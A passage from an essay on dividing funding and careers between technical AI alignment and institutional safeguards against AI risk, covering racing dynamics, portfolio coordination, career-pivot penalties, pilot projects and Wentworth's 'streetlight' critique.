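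Institutional and technical safeguards may be less independent than they look, because competition can defeat both. A law or a trained official won't have the same flaws as a training method, but competition gives the pump maker a reason to drop its approvals and an AI developer a reason to reject any technique that makes its product slower or less capable. Dung and Mai therefore think political action is central to making developers willing and able to pay for safety, and they suggest that publicly funded projects may be better placed to develop the expensive techniques.

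The effect on priorities can be large. In another invented example, there is an even chance of a severe race to build and use AI. With a race, the agentic risk is 35% and the institutional risk is 18%. Without one, they are 5% and 2%. The averages are still 20% and 10%, and the chance of survival is about 73%. Halving the institutional risk in both cases raises the chance of survival by about three percentage points, while halving the chance of a race raises it by about ten.

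Nobody knows whether halving the chance of a race would cost three times as much as halving the institutional risk, or thirty times, though the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues thought that pragmatic precautions could cut the danger from racing by more than half. A funder who divides money into an agentic half and an institutional half could overlook work to reduce racing, because it belongs to neither. The funder would also need to check that a measure against racing doesn't create a new danger, as merging all the developers into one national laboratory might.

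### The field's mixture and one person's choice

Even if the field as a whole should spread its effort, not everyone in it necessarily should. In the smooth example, suppose the field currently spends 90 units on agentic work and 8 on institutional work, and a small foundation has one more unit to spend. That unit would add about 0.03 points if spent on agentic work and about 0.11 if spent on institutional work. If the foundation copied the ideal 74/24 split, it would lose most of the advantage of institutional work. It should put the whole unit into institutional work, and keep doing so each year until the field's overall split is near the ideal.

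That advice can fail if everybody follows it at once. If 40 small foundations noticed the same gap and each gave one unit to institutional work, the field would overshoot. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together*, a guide from a non-profit that advises people on careers, calls it "single-player" thinking to choose as though everyone else's actions were fixed. It recommends a portfolio approach instead:

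1. List the best opportunities open to the whole community.
2. Work out how the community should ideally divide its people among them.
3. Move it towards that division by doing what one is relatively best placed to do.

For a community that agreed completely on its priorities, 80,000 Hours guesses at about 40% of effort for the most effective area, 23% for the next one or two, 12% for research on priorities, 15% for neglected areas that might turn out to be important, and 10% for areas where success is likely. It warns that any of these numbers could easily be wrong by ten points or more. The split applies to the community, so nobody has to divide their own week in those proportions. In *Doing good together*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that people can coordinate deliberately without treating the group as an agent with duties of its own. The third step therefore remains a question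 for each person.

Coordination matters most when a project needs a minimum amount of funding, or threshold, to achieve anything. If an institutional project needs 60 units and six foundations have ten units each, none of them can achieve anything alone, and each may prefer to wait and see whether the others pay. 80,000 Hours says this kind of waiting drags out fundraising and makes it hard for charities to plan. It suggests that interested donors each cover a share of the gap proportional to their annual giving. Conditional pledges would be safer for a project with a threshold, since each foundation would owe its ten units only if the other five signed up.

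Careers are harder to adjust than grants. 80,000 Hours gives the example of someone with medical training who believes AI is a bigger risk than pandemics but may still do more good by working on pandemics, because few others in the community could. Likewise, an employment lawyer who expects misaligned AI to be the greater danger might contribute more by drafting rules on human participation than by spending years learning machine learning.

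Research on scientists who change fields supports this caution. Hill, Yin and colleagues studied millions of papers and patents and found a "pivot penalty", meaning that the further researchers moved from their previous work, the less impact their new work had. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) reports a penalty for students too, although they have less reputation and fewer contacts to lose than established researchers. It covers 171,347 applications for doctoral study at a large American university. Among applicants with similar grades and backgrounds, those who made a switch of average size were 5.3% less likely to get a place. Those who enrolled also took longer to finish, with a rate of graduating that was 10.7% lower at any given time, and they were no more likely than others to produce exceptionally influential work.

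Those penalties are moderate, and they fall on individuals. As Xiang and colleagues point out, a field can gain from newcomers even when the newcomers suffer, as biology did when physicists helped found molecular biology. Institutional work on AI risk also has few established insiders for a newcomer to compete with. Still, the results count against telling alignment researchers to switch because a formula shows the other area is neglected. Recruiting people who already understand tax offices, courts or procurement would probably carry a smaller penalty. For those who switch, a mentor in the new field may help. In the same data, applicants with a recommender from the field they wanted to enter seemed to avoid about three-quarters of the admissions penalty, although that result wasn't statistically significant on the main measure.

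### Small bets and the lure of easier work

A funder can also spread money to learn. In the smooth example, suppose nobody knows how productive institutional work is. There is a 20% chance that it matches agentic work, with a multiplier of 3, and an 80% chance that its multiplier is only 0.5. The average is 1, so a funder who has to decide immediately would still choose the 74/24 split and expect 16.17 points. If a pilot project costing two units could first reveal the true multiplier, the funder could adjust the split and expect 16.36 points. If the pilot cost seven units, the expected total would be 16.15, slightly less than without the pilot.

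The gain is small because a mixed portfolio was already a decent choice under either answer. But results are worth more to a whole field than to one donor, because everybody can use them. This is one reason 80,000 Hours suggests that a community spend 5–30% of its resources on gathering information, through research or by trying new approaches.

However, small pilots can mislead funders. If institutional work achieves nothing below 60 units, a five-unit pilot will fail even when a full programme would succeed. A better pilot would carry out one part of the plan at full strength. For example, a foundation could pay for one tax office to work without AI for a full week. The foundation would learn more from this than from sending a training leaflet to every tax office in the country.

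Simulations of scientific communities give some further support for variety. In *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (2018), communities that relied mainly on one research strategy tended to do badly on at least one measure of progress, while a mixture of four strategies offset the weaknesses of each. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) finds that simulated scientists who adopt whichever theories appear to be succeeding can weed out excellent ideas. Neither model shows how much variety is enough, and the more recent results depend heavily on what the truth is like and how good scientists are at making theories. But both describe a danger for funders, who see a project's apparent success long before they can know whether it reduced the risk of catastrophe.

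John Wentworth's essay *The Field of AI Alignment* argues that this has already happened to alignment research. It compares most of the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. In the essay's example, a new researcher called Alice takes on a hard problem, correctly realises after a few months that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for technical governance. Another, Bob, chooses an easier problem, produces results, and gets another grant. Over the years the field fills up with people like Bob, whether or not his problem matters. Wentworth thinks AI companies add to this effect by adopting whichever theory of safety is most compatible with building AI quickly.

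This selection can be strong. In a hypothetical portfolio of 100 projects, half easy and half hard, a funder renews a grant only if it produces a visible result. If easy projects do so 80% of the time in each round and hard ones 10%, about 32 easy projects and at most one or two hard ones will remain after two rounds, even though the funder never decided to abandon the hard problem.

Many alignment researchers reject the essay's diagnosis. One reviewer replied in a comment that much of what it calls searching under the streetlight is correct prioritisation, since effort does the most good on tractable problems. That reply is convincing if the easier work removes part of the danger or teaches people how to approach the rest, but much less so if the hard problem is a bottleneck. In the survival table, when the agentic risk is 80%, halving the institutional risk raises the chance of survival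 by only one percentage point.

A mixed portfolio could make the drift worse, because it gives people a respectable alternative whenever the hardest problem seems hopeless. Alice's move into governance may have been right for her, but if everyone in her position does the same, nobody will be left working on the problem she abandoned. The same thing can happen within institutional work. A study of hiring data produces a publishable result within a year, whereas persuading a ministry to work without its AI agents for a drill might take three years, and the ministry might then fail. A funder who wants either hard problem solved should set aside part of the budget for it and renew those grants as readily for a clear account of why an attempt failed as for a success.
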